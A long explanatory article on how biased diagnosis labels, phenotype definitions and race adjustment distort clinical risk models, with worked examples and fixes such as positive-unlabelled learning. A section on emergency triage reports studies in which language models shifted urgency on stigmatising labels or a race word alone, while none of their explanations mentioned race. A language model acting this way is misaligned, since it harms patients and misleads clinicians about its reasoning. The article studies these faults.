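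With the figures from the earlier example, the model would again predict 24% for group A and 18% for group B. A clinician who read these as the chances of illness would underestimate both, with an error twice as large for group B.

A next-code model may also distinguish the groups more easily, because the sequence contains details of where, when and how often a person received care, and these often differ between groups. Long COVID is an extreme case. Doctors in the veterans' health system used the dedicated code far more often than those at Beth Israel Deaconess, so a model trained on records from both would learn to predict the code in one system and not in the other. If it could identify the system from the pattern of visits and tests, it would assign very different risks to patients with the same symptoms.

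When a model generates a patient's future records, small gaps between groups at the visit, the test, the diagnosis and the coding multiply, just as they do in real records. The model also reproduces delays. If doctors typically diagnose diabetes two years later in one group than in others, the model will place the diagnosis two years later in that group's generated records, and a hospital that used those dates to plan screening would screen the group too late.

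Training on more records does not solve this, just as increasing the sample from 100 patients to 10,000 made the wrong answer more precise without correcting it. Developers also cannot directly copy the solution from the cost study, because a next-code model has thousands of labels instead of one. But they can train the model further on a smaller group of patients with a better outcome measure, such as survey answers or test results from people researchers examined regardless of symptoms. This would adjust the model's predictions to the better labels while keeping what it had learned about the course of disease.

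Testing these models also requires outside information. If researchers hide the last year of each record and check whether the model predicts the codes in it, a model that has learned to predict fewer diagnoses in group B will score well. Equal accuracy across racial groups would show only that the model predicts coding equally well in each. Outcomes from another source, such as deaths in a national register, would make a stronger test, although they cover only part of what the model predicts.

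## When recorded conditions are inputs, and whether race should be one too

A model with accurate training labels can still underestimate one group's risk, because its inputs also depend on phenotype definitions. If a definition of hypertension misses more cases in one group, a record of "no hypertension" is less reliable for that group. Some researchers want to correct for this with race adjustment, which means using a patient's recorded race as an input to a clinical formula or model. Many hospitals, however, are removing race from their formulas, most famously the one for kidney function.

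### Why "no record of it" reassures too much

Suppose half the people in each of two groups have hypertension. Over ten years, 6% of people with hypertension and 2% of people without it have a stroke. A phenotype definition identifies 90% of hypertension cases in group A and 50% in group B, with no false positives in either group.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension on record | 450 | 250 |
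| Strokes among them | 27 (6.0%) | 15 (6.0%) |
| No hypertension on record | 550 | 750 |
| People among them who have it anyway | 50 | 250 |
| Strokes among people with none on record | 13 (2.4%) | 25 (3.3%) |

A recorded diagnosis of hypertension means the same in both groups, but the absence of one should reassure a doctor less in group B, where a third of the people with no hypertension on record have the disease. The record also predicts stroke less well in group B. Hypertension triples the risk of stroke in both groups, but people with a recorded diagnosis have 2.5 times the risk of those without one in group A and only 1.8 times in group B.

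Among patients with no recorded hypertension, a model that includes group as an input would predict a risk of 2.4% for group A and 3.3% for group B. A model without that input would average the two and predict 2.9% for everybody, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. If a clinic used the second model and offered preventive treatment at a predicted risk of 3%, it would offer none to these patients in group B, although their average risk is above the threshold.

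The damage depends on how common the condition is. If only 5% of people had hypertension, those with a blank would have a risk of 2.0% in group A and 2.1% in group B, because hardly any of them would have hypertension.

### Family history and colorectal cancer

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested this reasoning on family history, which hospitals record less often for Black patients than for white patients. The data came from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, about 69% of them Black and 31% white. Most had joined through community health centres. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more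 likely to develop the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

Among white participants, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38), after adjustment for age. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), which shows no detectable association.

The team then built two risk models with the inputs of an existing government tool, such as age, sex, past screening, smoking and diet. One ignored race. The other added two terms, one for being Black and one for the combination of being Black and reporting a family history:

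log odds of cancer = other inputs + a × (family history) + b × (Black) + c × (family history × Black)

The last term lets family history count for more in one group than in the other. The fitted values give these odds, relative to a white participant who reports no family history and is otherwise the same:

| | No family history reported | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
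| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model used an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups.

Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, race adjustment raised the share who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. The published rates imply that about 72% of the people who developed cancer within ten years were Black. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, and both models predict cancer weakly. The adjustment mostly moved Black participants up in the risk ranking relative to white participants. This matters a good deal for who gets screened, but it does little to distinguish future patients from healthy people within each group.

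Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reporting of family history among Black participants is an important contributor to these results. The pattern remained when they added education, income and insurance to the analysis, and when they coded the answers and the cancers in other ways. But under-reporting by itself can explain only a little of the pattern, because colorectal cancer in a close relative is uncommon. If 10% of Black participants had a family history but only 5.9% reported it, and those who failed to report it were otherwise typical, the odds ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.69. For it to fall to 0.98, nearly all the positive reports from Black participants would have to be wrong, perhaps because people confused one cancer with another. Chance may also have contributed, since the published rates imply only about 50 cancers among Black participants with a reported family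 history.

The adjusted model makes the same predictions whatever explains the gap, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is poor recording of family history, careful interviews could eventually make the race terms unnecessary. The paper also mentions worse access to screening and where participants live. If Black participants' higher risk comes mainly from these, better family histories would leave most of the gap in place.

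### A multiplier for kidney function

In the kidney formula, race adjustment works in the opposite direction. Doctors rarely measure directly how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A value below 60 that lasts three months or more means chronic kidney disease.

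The formula that American laboratories widely used from 2009, known as CKD-EPI, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient's record said "Black". Take two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, for whom the formula gives 55 before the multiplier:

- white patient: 55, which is below 60 and counts as chronic kidney disease
- Black patient: 55 × 1.159 = 64, which does not

The multiplier changed the classification of every Black patient whose unadjusted result was between 52 and 60. It also delayed access to transplants. American patients can start accumulating waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20, but a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to 17.3 before the formula reported 20. For someone losing two points a year, this meant a delay of about 16 months. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation kept Black patients from transplants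 for years.

The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, explain that researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, which was a conjecture. Even if it were true on average, it would be wrong for a slight Black woman or a muscular white man, and the formula had no input for muscle mass.

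In 2021, researchers refitted the formula without race, and a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that laboratories adopt it immediately. Because the researchers refitted the whole formula instead of just deleting the race multiplier, results changed for everybody. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), a blog post, cites a projection that the change would reclassify 584,000 Black adults into a more advanced stage of kidney disease and lead to 41,800 more referrals to specialists.

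Observed results are scarcer. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from four clinical tools, including the kidney formula. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, a summary from an association of nursing leaders, 721 patients then moved onto or up the transplant list. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) adds that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. Some of the 63 might have received one anyway. The change did more to correct the order of the list than to shorten it, because donor kidneys are scarce and a transplant for one patient usually means a longer wait for another.

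*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 formula unevenly. Across medicine, a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF.

The race-free formula also makes errors. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which leaving race out made the formula underestimate kidney function in Black people compared with white people. An estimate that is too low brings earlier diagnosis and referral, but it could also lead to undertreatment, because doctors use eGFR to set drug doses. Which error does more harm depends on what the doctor is deciding.

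### The case for removing race

Critics of race adjustment first argue that race is a social category and tells a doctor little about an individual's body. Horsfall and colleagues call it an imprecise proxy for genetic variation and lifelong exposures. Defenders can accept this, because a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. A postcode has no biological effect on arteries, yet it helps to predict heart disease. The critics' better reply is that a proxy can stop working without anyone noticing. If the link between race and family history comes from rushed interviews, a model fitted elsewhere will give wrong answers at a clinic that interviews everyone properly.

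They also argue that race adjustment can make damage look normal. In the 19th century the American plantation physician Samuel Cartwright found that enslaved Black people had about 20% less lung capacity than free white people, and took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for living conditions, and manufacturers later built a version of that figure into lung function software around the world. If poverty and polluted air cause part of the gap, a formula that sets a lower normal value for Black patients will classify some of the resulting disease as normal. I find no good answer to this objection when a formula defines what is normal. The objection is weaker for a model that predicts cancer, because race adjustment then raises the predicted risk for people who do fall ill more often.

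Critics also worry that race adjustment steers care away from Black patients. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones argued this in a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Zink and colleagues summarise the concern as Black patients being moved into lower risk categories and so getting less screening and prevention. This fits the kidney formula well, but not every tool. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists a heart disease calculator that gives Black patients a higher risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Race adjustment in the colorectal cancer model also moved Black participants towards more care.

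### The case for keeping it

Supporters of race adjustment argue that a risk model should estimate each patient's risk as accurately as possible. If patients with the same recorded facts have different risks in different racial groups, a model without race will underestimate risk for one group and overestimate it for another, as in the hypertension example. Supporters expect more accurate estimates to lead to better decisions.

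Income, insurance and the number of recent visits might replace race as an input. They are closer to the reasons why records differ, and a clinic can ask about them without sorting patients by race. This is worth trying, but in the colorectal cancer study the race terms still mattered after the researchers added education, income and insurance.

It is less certain that better estimates lead to better decisions. Khor and colleagues examined this in 4,230 Kaiser Permanente Southern California patients who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, and assumed that doctors would monitor a patient closely if the predicted risk was 5% or more. They set the threshold low because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. One model omitted race and ethnicity, while another included them and allowed their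 effect to vary with the stage of the cancer.

The table compares the two models, with approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Recurrences | Missed, without race → with race | False alarms, without race → with race | Net benefit, without race → with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 214 | 7 → 17 | 1,406 → 1,305 | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 76 | 6 → 5 | 310 → 358 | 72.5% → 70.9% |
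| Hispanic | 122 | 15 → 11 | 571 → 617 | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 61 | 6 → 1 | 276 → 351 | 65.7% → 67.5% |

The models with and without race each missed about 34 recurrences in total. The model that included race missed about ten more among white patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. It also produced about 170 more false alarms among the three minority groups.

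Net benefit weighs recurrences found against false alarms and is given here as a percentage of the best possible result. A 5% threshold implies that finding one recurrence is worth 19 false alarms (95 ÷ 5). By this measure, including race made the model slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly worse for Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everybody closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than either model.

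Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer on several measures. Predictions for Black patients became much better calibrated, but their AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. That fall narrowed the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups, but worsening performance for one group is a poor way to achieve equality. With so few missed recurrences in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

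More elaborate uses of race did worse. Fitting a separate model for each group lowered the AUC for every group, including from 0.72 to 0.68 for Hispanic patients. A model fitted to about 500 people, with 60 or 70 recurrences among them, fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

Whether race should be an input can depend on how the result is used, as lung function tests show. In 2023 the main American and European societies for lung medicine endorsed formulas without race. Removing race lowers Black patients' lung function results, which can help them qualify for treatment or benefits but can also make them appear unfit for work or surgery. Studies reviewed by Horsfall and colleagues estimate that the switch would shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and double the number of Black adults eligible for disability payments. It would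 also disqualify more Black applicants from jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the switch cut the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. A 2024 review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context.

### Flawed inputs and flawed labels

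Race adjustment lets a model learn how the outcome differs between groups whose records look the same. This is a real difference in risk when the outcome is recorded accurately. But if the recorded outcome misses more cases in one group, the model learns that recording gap instead, and including race makes its predictions worse for that group. Zink and colleagues list biased labels among the situations where race adjustment may fail.

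The next table shows both models applied to the hypertension example and to the earlier example of label bias, in which both groups had a true risk of 30% but the labels captured 80% of cases in one group and 60% in the other. The last row combines the two problems. It covers people with no recorded hypertension, under the assumption that the labels capture 90% of strokes in group A and 60% in group B.

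| What is wrong | True risk, A and B | Prediction without race, A and B | Prediction with race, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2.4% and 3.3% | 2.9% and 2.9% | 2.4% and 3.3% |
| Labels | 30% and 30% | 21% and 21% | 24% and 18% |
| Both | 2.4% and 3.3% | 2.1% and 2.1% | 2.1% and 2.0% |

Adding race corrects the predictions when only the inputs are flawed, but when only the labels are flawed, it creates a gap in predicted risk between two groups that are equally at risk. When both are flawed, neither model predicts risk correctly, and the one that includes race ranks the higher-risk group slightly below the other. Having both flaws is probably common, because a record that omits a patient's hypertension may also omit their minor stroke.

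Developers should therefore ask where the outcome data came from before they decide whether to include race. Zink and colleagues identified cancers from state registries, death records and follow-up surveys, so a participant could count as a case without returning to a particular clinic. Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care. They had validated this definition in their data, but if it missed more recurrences in one group, a model that included race would have predicted fewer recurrences in that group.

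### Can a model be blind to race?

Other inputs can still carry information about race after race itself is removed. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell Black from white intensive care patients using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 patients from each group on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74, so given one Black and one white patient chosen at random, it would correctly identify which was which about three times in four.

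The pulse oximeter was the largest source of this information. Models that used its readings along with heart and breathing rates had an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured through a line in the artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. The median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, although the arterial measurements were nearly equal. The models had largely detected the oximeter's known error in people with darker skin. How often staff took the measurements revealed little (AUC 0.57).

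An AUC of 0.74 is far too low to identify race reliably, and among patients with heart failure the same model did no better than chance. A model that could infer race would do so only where this helped it predict its training label, but those are the cases in which label bias does harm. A full record, with addresses, insurance and years of visits, contains far more information about race than four vital signs do, so a developer who deletes the race field from a model that uses full records can't assume that the model has stopped distinguishing between groups.

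Assuming the opposite, that a model's other inputs will supply whatever information race would have added, is no safer. The race-blind colorectal cancer model had more than a dozen inputs and still underestimated Black participants' risk. A hidden proxy for race may slightly correct for poor records while also passing on some bias from the labels, and nobody can tell how large each effect is without recording patients' race and comparing results across groups. A hospital that stops collecting data on race in order to be fair can no longer make that comparison.

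### Language models that read labels as text

Conventional models receive a recorded condition as a yes or no, but a large language model processes it as text, so the same condition can affect its answer differently depending on how it was worded.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, an October 2026 news release from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, describes a test of this in emergency triage, the decision about who needs care first. UT Southwestern researchers took records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival. They asked three open language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance. The researchers then added details such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency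 visits and checked whether the answers changed.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main figures from 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient who would later deteriorate as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording increased this effect by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with neutral wording.

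These are the highest figures for any model. They also count changes in only one direction, because the researchers added the label to the patient who was going to get worse. Adding it to the healthier patient could have pushed the model towards the right answer. The figures therefore measure how strongly a label affects a model, and the overall loss of accuracy in a real waiting room could be smaller.

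The paired phrases do not always state the same fact. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe patients in different conditions, and a doctor would want to know which was true. Some of the measured effect of wording may therefore be a response to medical content. Still, *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) also reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions.

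Adding race, language or insurance to the summaries did not cause consistent harmful shifts in the Dallas study. Demographic bias could still arise indirectly, even when the summaries omit race, if clinicians use stigmatising labels more often for some groups. Velichkovska and colleagues cite research in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as white patients to have a negative description in their records. Suppose such a description appears in 10% of Black patients' records and 4% of white patients' records, and causes a patient who has one to lose priority in 9% of comparisons. Black patients would then lose priority because of the description in about 9 of every 1,000 comparisons, and white patients in about 4.

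Another study from the same month did find a consistent effect of race. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the word for the patient's race. Five language models rated the urgency of each case on the usual five-level scale. The rating changed by at least one level in about 8% of readings, and in 462 of the 574 changes the version with a Black patient was rated more urgent. The average effect was small, about the same as moving 5 patients in 100 up by one level, while the models' typical error was between 0.7 and 1.0 levels.

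The two results are compatible, because a study that counts patients who wrongly lost priority would not record a word that raises priority as harmful. The choice of models may also matter, since Alexander reports that the Dallas results varied a lot between models. The models gave Black patients extra urgency in response to the word itself, without evidence that these particular patients were sicker, and in a crowded department moving one patient up makes someone else wait. The extra urgency is therefore hard to justify as a correction for years of undertreatment.

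Wang and colleagues also arranged the models in teams, in which five copies of one model discussed each case before a final step combined their answers. Every arrangement still favoured the Black version. Removing race words at the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because those words had already affected the copies' ratings and test orders. In a rerun that asked for explanations, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

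Removing the word before any copy read the case did close the gap, with almost no change in accuracy. This worked because the two versions differed only in that word. Real records contain many other clues to a patient's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 characteristics that can stand in for background and found discriminatory behaviour through those as well.

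## Ways to correct the definitions and the models

Hospitals and developers can collect the missing information, rewrite the definition, train the model differently or adjust its output. The later in this sequence they act, the less they can correct, because adjusting a model's output cannot reveal which unflagged patients were ill.

### Asking and testing more patients

The most direct remedy is to fill the gaps in patients' records. Dementia is a good test of this remedy because up to 60% of cases go undiagnosed in American primary care, according to *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*. Black and Hispanic people are less likely than white people to receive a timely diagnosis, although their risk of dementia is higher.

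*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in nine Indianapolis clinics that serve low-income neighbourhoods. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older and had no dementia diagnosis, and 55% were Black. Three clinics provided usual care, three used an algorithm that estimates dementia risk from existing records, and three used the algorithm and also invited patients to complete a ten-question survey about their memory and daily life, which takes less than three minutes. Doctors in the six clinics using the algorithm received a message about any positive result, advising them to refer the patient to a memory clinic.

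| Clinics | Patients | New diagnosis within 12 months | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% | – |
| Algorithm alone | 1,300 | 10.3% | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) |
| Algorithm and questionnaire | 2,301 | 15.4% | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |

The algorithm alone did not increase diagnoses, but combining it with the questionnaire did. Patients' answers cannot explain most of that gain, because only 476 of the 2,301 patients completed the questionnaire. The published counts imply that 13.7% of those 476 received a diagnosis, compared with 15.9% of the patients who did not complete it. The invitations may have started conversations about memory, or the three clinics may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment did not account for. The main results combine all patients, so they do not show whether the gap between racial groups narrowed.

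Asking patients simple questions can fill gaps in their records quickly. In *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool*, a clinic invited all 4,355 of its primary care patients to answer nine questions about cancer in the family. Of these, 77% answered every question and 10% answered none. A "no" in the record then means that the patient answered no, which GARDE could not infer from a blank family history.

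But 84% of the patients who gave their race were white, and 99% spoke English, so the pilot provides little evidence about the groups whose family histories are most often missing. Most people answered through the online patient portal, where 75% completed every item, compared with 90% in person. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* warns that portal messages mainly reach people who are already comfortable online. A clinic that asked only through its portal could first fill in the records that were already most complete, widening the gap between groups that it meant to close.

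### Revising a definition in six steps

Some sick patients have evidence of their illness in the record, but the definition doesn't accept it. Rewriting the definition can recover these cases. Sun and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. List the groups to compare, such as those defined by race, gender, ethnicity and age.
2. Decide which measure of fairness matters most for the intended use.
3. Write the definition with that priority in mind.
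4. Obtain a reference standard for some of the patients, or a silver standard if that is impossible.
5. Measure the definition's performance in each group.
6. Revise the clauses that seem to cause a gap, then measure again.

The second step comes early because a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick one that makes its definition look fair. Sun and colleagues also want developers to publish the whole process, including the results for each group.

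Their example of a revision is to drop a requirement for a year of continuous observation. To see the possible drawbacks, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people in each of two groups have a condition. The requirement is met by 90% of people in group A and 70% in group B, whether or not they have the condition. Among people who meet it, the definition finds 90% of cases and wrongly selects 1% of people without the condition. Among people with shorter records, it would find 60% of cases and wrongly select 3% of people without the condition, because there is less evidence to confirm or rule it out.

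| | Group A, year required | Group A, requirement dropped | Group B, year required | Group B, requirement dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 810 | 870 | 630 | 810 |
| Wrongly selected | 81 | 108 | 63 | 144 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 87% | 63% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value | 90.9% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 84.9% |

The revision finds 240 more cases but also produces 108 more false positives. The gap in sensitivity shrinks from 18 points to 6. However, 81 of the extra false positives are in group B, and the predictive values, which were equal, now differ by four points. The revision is worth making for an eye examination reminder. For a drug with serious side effects, a hospital might accept the short records only after someone has read the chart.

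The revision would also be a mistake in a definition of *new* cases, because without a period of earlier observation, software cannot tell a new diagnosis from an old one in a patient who has just changed doctors.

In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, adding dementia drugs to a definition based on diagnosis codes raised its sensitivity, and specificity was high. The revised definition still missed 18 people whom chart reviewers identified. The study found no racial disparity in diagnosis. Doctors rarely prescribe dementia drugs to people they don't think have dementia, so this kind of revision mostly finds patients whose diagnosis was never coded and can do little for patients who were never diagnosed.

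### Treating unrecorded cases as unknown

Positive-unlabelled learning treats patients with a diagnosis as known cases and everyone else as unlabelled, instead of making the usual assumption that patients without a diagnosis are healthy. The unlabelled group includes both healthy people and people with undiagnosed illness.

The simplest version assumes that the diagnosed patients are a random sample of everyone with the disease. Developers can then train an ordinary model to predict diagnoses and divide its predictions by c, the share of ill people who have a diagnosis. In the earlier example of label bias, dividing one group's prediction of 24% by 0.8 and the other's prediction of 18% by 0.6 gives the correct risk of 30% for both.

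The share of cases that are diagnosed, c, is hard to estimate. A prediction of 18% is equally consistent with a true risk of 30% with 60% of cases diagnosed and a true risk of 20% with 90% diagnosed. Since c cannot be calculated from the records without further assumptions, it usually has to come from a survey or a study that examined people directly. The value also has to be accurate for each group. A hospital that used the average of 70% for everyone would get corrected risks of 34% for group A and 26% for group B, so the gap between the groups would remain.

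The random-sample assumption is also usually false. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* notes that people with severe symptoms are more likely to receive a diagnosis, that stigma discourages disclosure, and that the people who assign the labels can under-represent some groups. In the same example, the model predicted 27% for the half of group B who had a regular doctor and 9% for the half who didn't. Everyone's true risk is 30%, but dividing both predictions by the group's average of 0.6 gives 45% and 15%, which are correct only on average.

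Newer methods let the chance of a diagnosis vary with the patient's characteristics, but they must also estimate that chance. *PUe* (2026), a method designed to handle biased labelling, raised the AUC of four existing methods by only 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on an Alzheimer's dataset. *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2022) adds a final adjustment intended to give two groups similar rates of true and false positives.

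### Pseudo-labels for untested patients

Laboratory tests supply something that diagnosis codes don't, which is a group of patients known to be free of the disease. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens use those results to correct for disparate censorship. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model of the disease on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, using the record and the patient's group.
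3. Give each untested patient a pseudo-label, which is the first model's estimate of that patient's risk, instead of a zero.
4. Retrain the disease model on the test results and pseudo-labels together, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

During retraining, the software also compares each estimate with what the record should contain:

P(positive result on record) = P(ill) × P(tested)

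The absence of a positive result is some evidence against illness if doctors nearly always test similar patients, but hardly any if they seldom do. For example, two untested patients might both have pseudo-labels of 30%. If the model could fit each patient separately, one round of retraining would lower the estimate to about 24% for a patient who had a 90% chance of being tested, but only to 29% for one who had a 20% chance. Retraining therefore lowers the estimated risk of an undertested group by less.

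Chang and Wiens first tried this on artificial patients, whose true condition they knew. In the main example, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. Their method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Discarding the untested patients gave a higher median (0.815), but across different patterns of disease its AUC fell as low as 0.623, while the lowest for the new method was 0.768.

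They then used the records of 5,301 intensive care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so they could hide some results to imitate biased testing and still know most patients' actual results. Their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results, though neither predicts sepsis well. Three of the eight alternatives left a smaller gap between Black and white patients, but one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

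The method assumes that, once the model accounts for the recorded inputs, a patient's group affects the chance of being tested but not the risk of disease. This assumption fails if the inputs are also less complete in one group, as in the hypertension example, and the method cannot correct for the missing data. It also cannot learn anything from the records about kinds of patients doctors never test.

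### Finding undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied positive-unlabelled learning to fairness in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They used the records of 97,403 patients aged 65 to 90, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's code.

They first trained a model to separate these patients from the rest, and labelled those who looked least like diagnosed patients as negative. They then labelled those who looked most like diagnosed patients as positive, until the share of positives in each racial or ethnic group matched an outside estimate of how common the disease is. They trained a final model on all these labels. They also set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the number of patients selected matched the number with a diagnosis or some indirect sign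 of dementia in the record.

| Group | Recorded prevalence | Outside estimate | Share the method counts as ill | Sensitivity, ordinary training | Sensitivity, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 18.7% | 45% | 80% |
| Black | 5.8% | 18.6% | 22% | 51% | 81% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 18.5% | 52% | 77% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.3% | 39% | 77% |

Sensitivity rose by 25 to 38 points, and the groups ended up within four points of one another. Positive predictive value was 77% to 80%, compared with 77% to 88% with ordinary training.

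These figures are impressive, but nobody reviewed charts to check them. Tran and colleagues counted an undiagnosed patient as a true case if the record contained an indirect sign, such as a dementia drug or a code for memory loss, mild cognitive impairment or another kind of dementia. Several of these codes were also among the model's most important inputs, so the test partly measures whether the model can detect codes already among its inputs. One memory loss code was the only sign for 44.6% of the undiagnosed patients counted as cases. When the team stopped counting that code as a sign, sensitivity fell to between 59% and 68%, and predictive value to between 53% and 67%.

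The third column of percentages is another reason for caution, because the method counts 19.3% of East Asian patients as having Alzheimer's disease, more than two and a half times the outside estimate. This is more likely to be because the method detects many kinds of cognitive problems than because UCLA's patients are sicker than the general population. If so, the method would still be useful for deciding whom to assess, but it would be a poor basis for recording a diagnosis or prescribing an Alzheimer's drug.

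Genetic data, which do not depend on what doctors wrote, give some support to the model's selections. Among white, Black and East Asian patients, those the model selected had, on average, more copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This was not the case among Hispanic patients, possibly because the variant has a weaker effect in that group.

The study also required at least five years of records and an average of one visit a year. It therefore left out people with the sparsest records, so the nearly equal sensitivities apply only to patients who see doctors regularly.

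### Forcing a model to treat groups equally

Developers can also leave the labels alone and constrain the model until its results meet a fairness standard. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identify and mitigate bias in electronic phenotyping*, compared nine ways of identifying pneumonia and sepsis, from a PheKB rule to neural networks, using intensive care records. They tried five corrections:

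- removing inputs that are strongly correlated with race or gender
- resampling the data so that the groups are the same size
- adding a penalty during training for selecting the groups at different rates
- training a second model to guess the patient's group from the first model's predictions, and penalising the first model when the guesses succeed
- setting a separate threshold for each group after training

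The team measured the gap between groups in the share of patients selected (demographic parity) and in sensitivity (equality of opportunity). The table gives the racial gaps for pneumonia with a logistic regression (a standard statistical method) that did not use race as an input. It omits the fourth correction because the team applied that one only to neural networks.

| Correction | Selection gap | Sensitivity gap |
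|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| Removing correlated inputs | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| Penalty during training | 0.126 | 0.026 |
| Resampling | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.025 | 0.247 |

Resampling and separate thresholds both reduced the selection gap, and Ding and colleagues call them simple and effective. But the separate thresholds also created a 25-percentage-point difference in sensitivity between the two groups, in a model that had found pneumonia equally well in both.

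This could happen if pneumonia was more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 56% of one group's patients in the sample had pneumonia and 42% of the other's did. A model that makes no errors would select 56% and 42%, a gap of 14 points. Changing the threshold to bring the first group down to 42% would reject 14 of every 56 patients who have pneumonia, or 25%. This is almost exactly the sensitivity gap that Ding and colleagues measured. The original selection gap probably reflected the make-up of the sample, and removing it meant missing patients who had pneumonia.

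The sample was unusual because the patients without pneumonia were all newborns. The team took 1,419 patients with a pneumonia diagnosis and drew the same number at random from the newborns in the database. A model can separate most adults with pneumonia from newborns without using any signs of pneumonia, because their drugs and diagnoses have so little in common, so a sensitivity gap of zero is easy to achieve. In a real hospital, the model would have to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure or a flare-up of asthma, where differences in how doctors test and code each demographic group could matter much more. Using newborns also made the selection gap depend on the racial mix of the babies born at one hospital.

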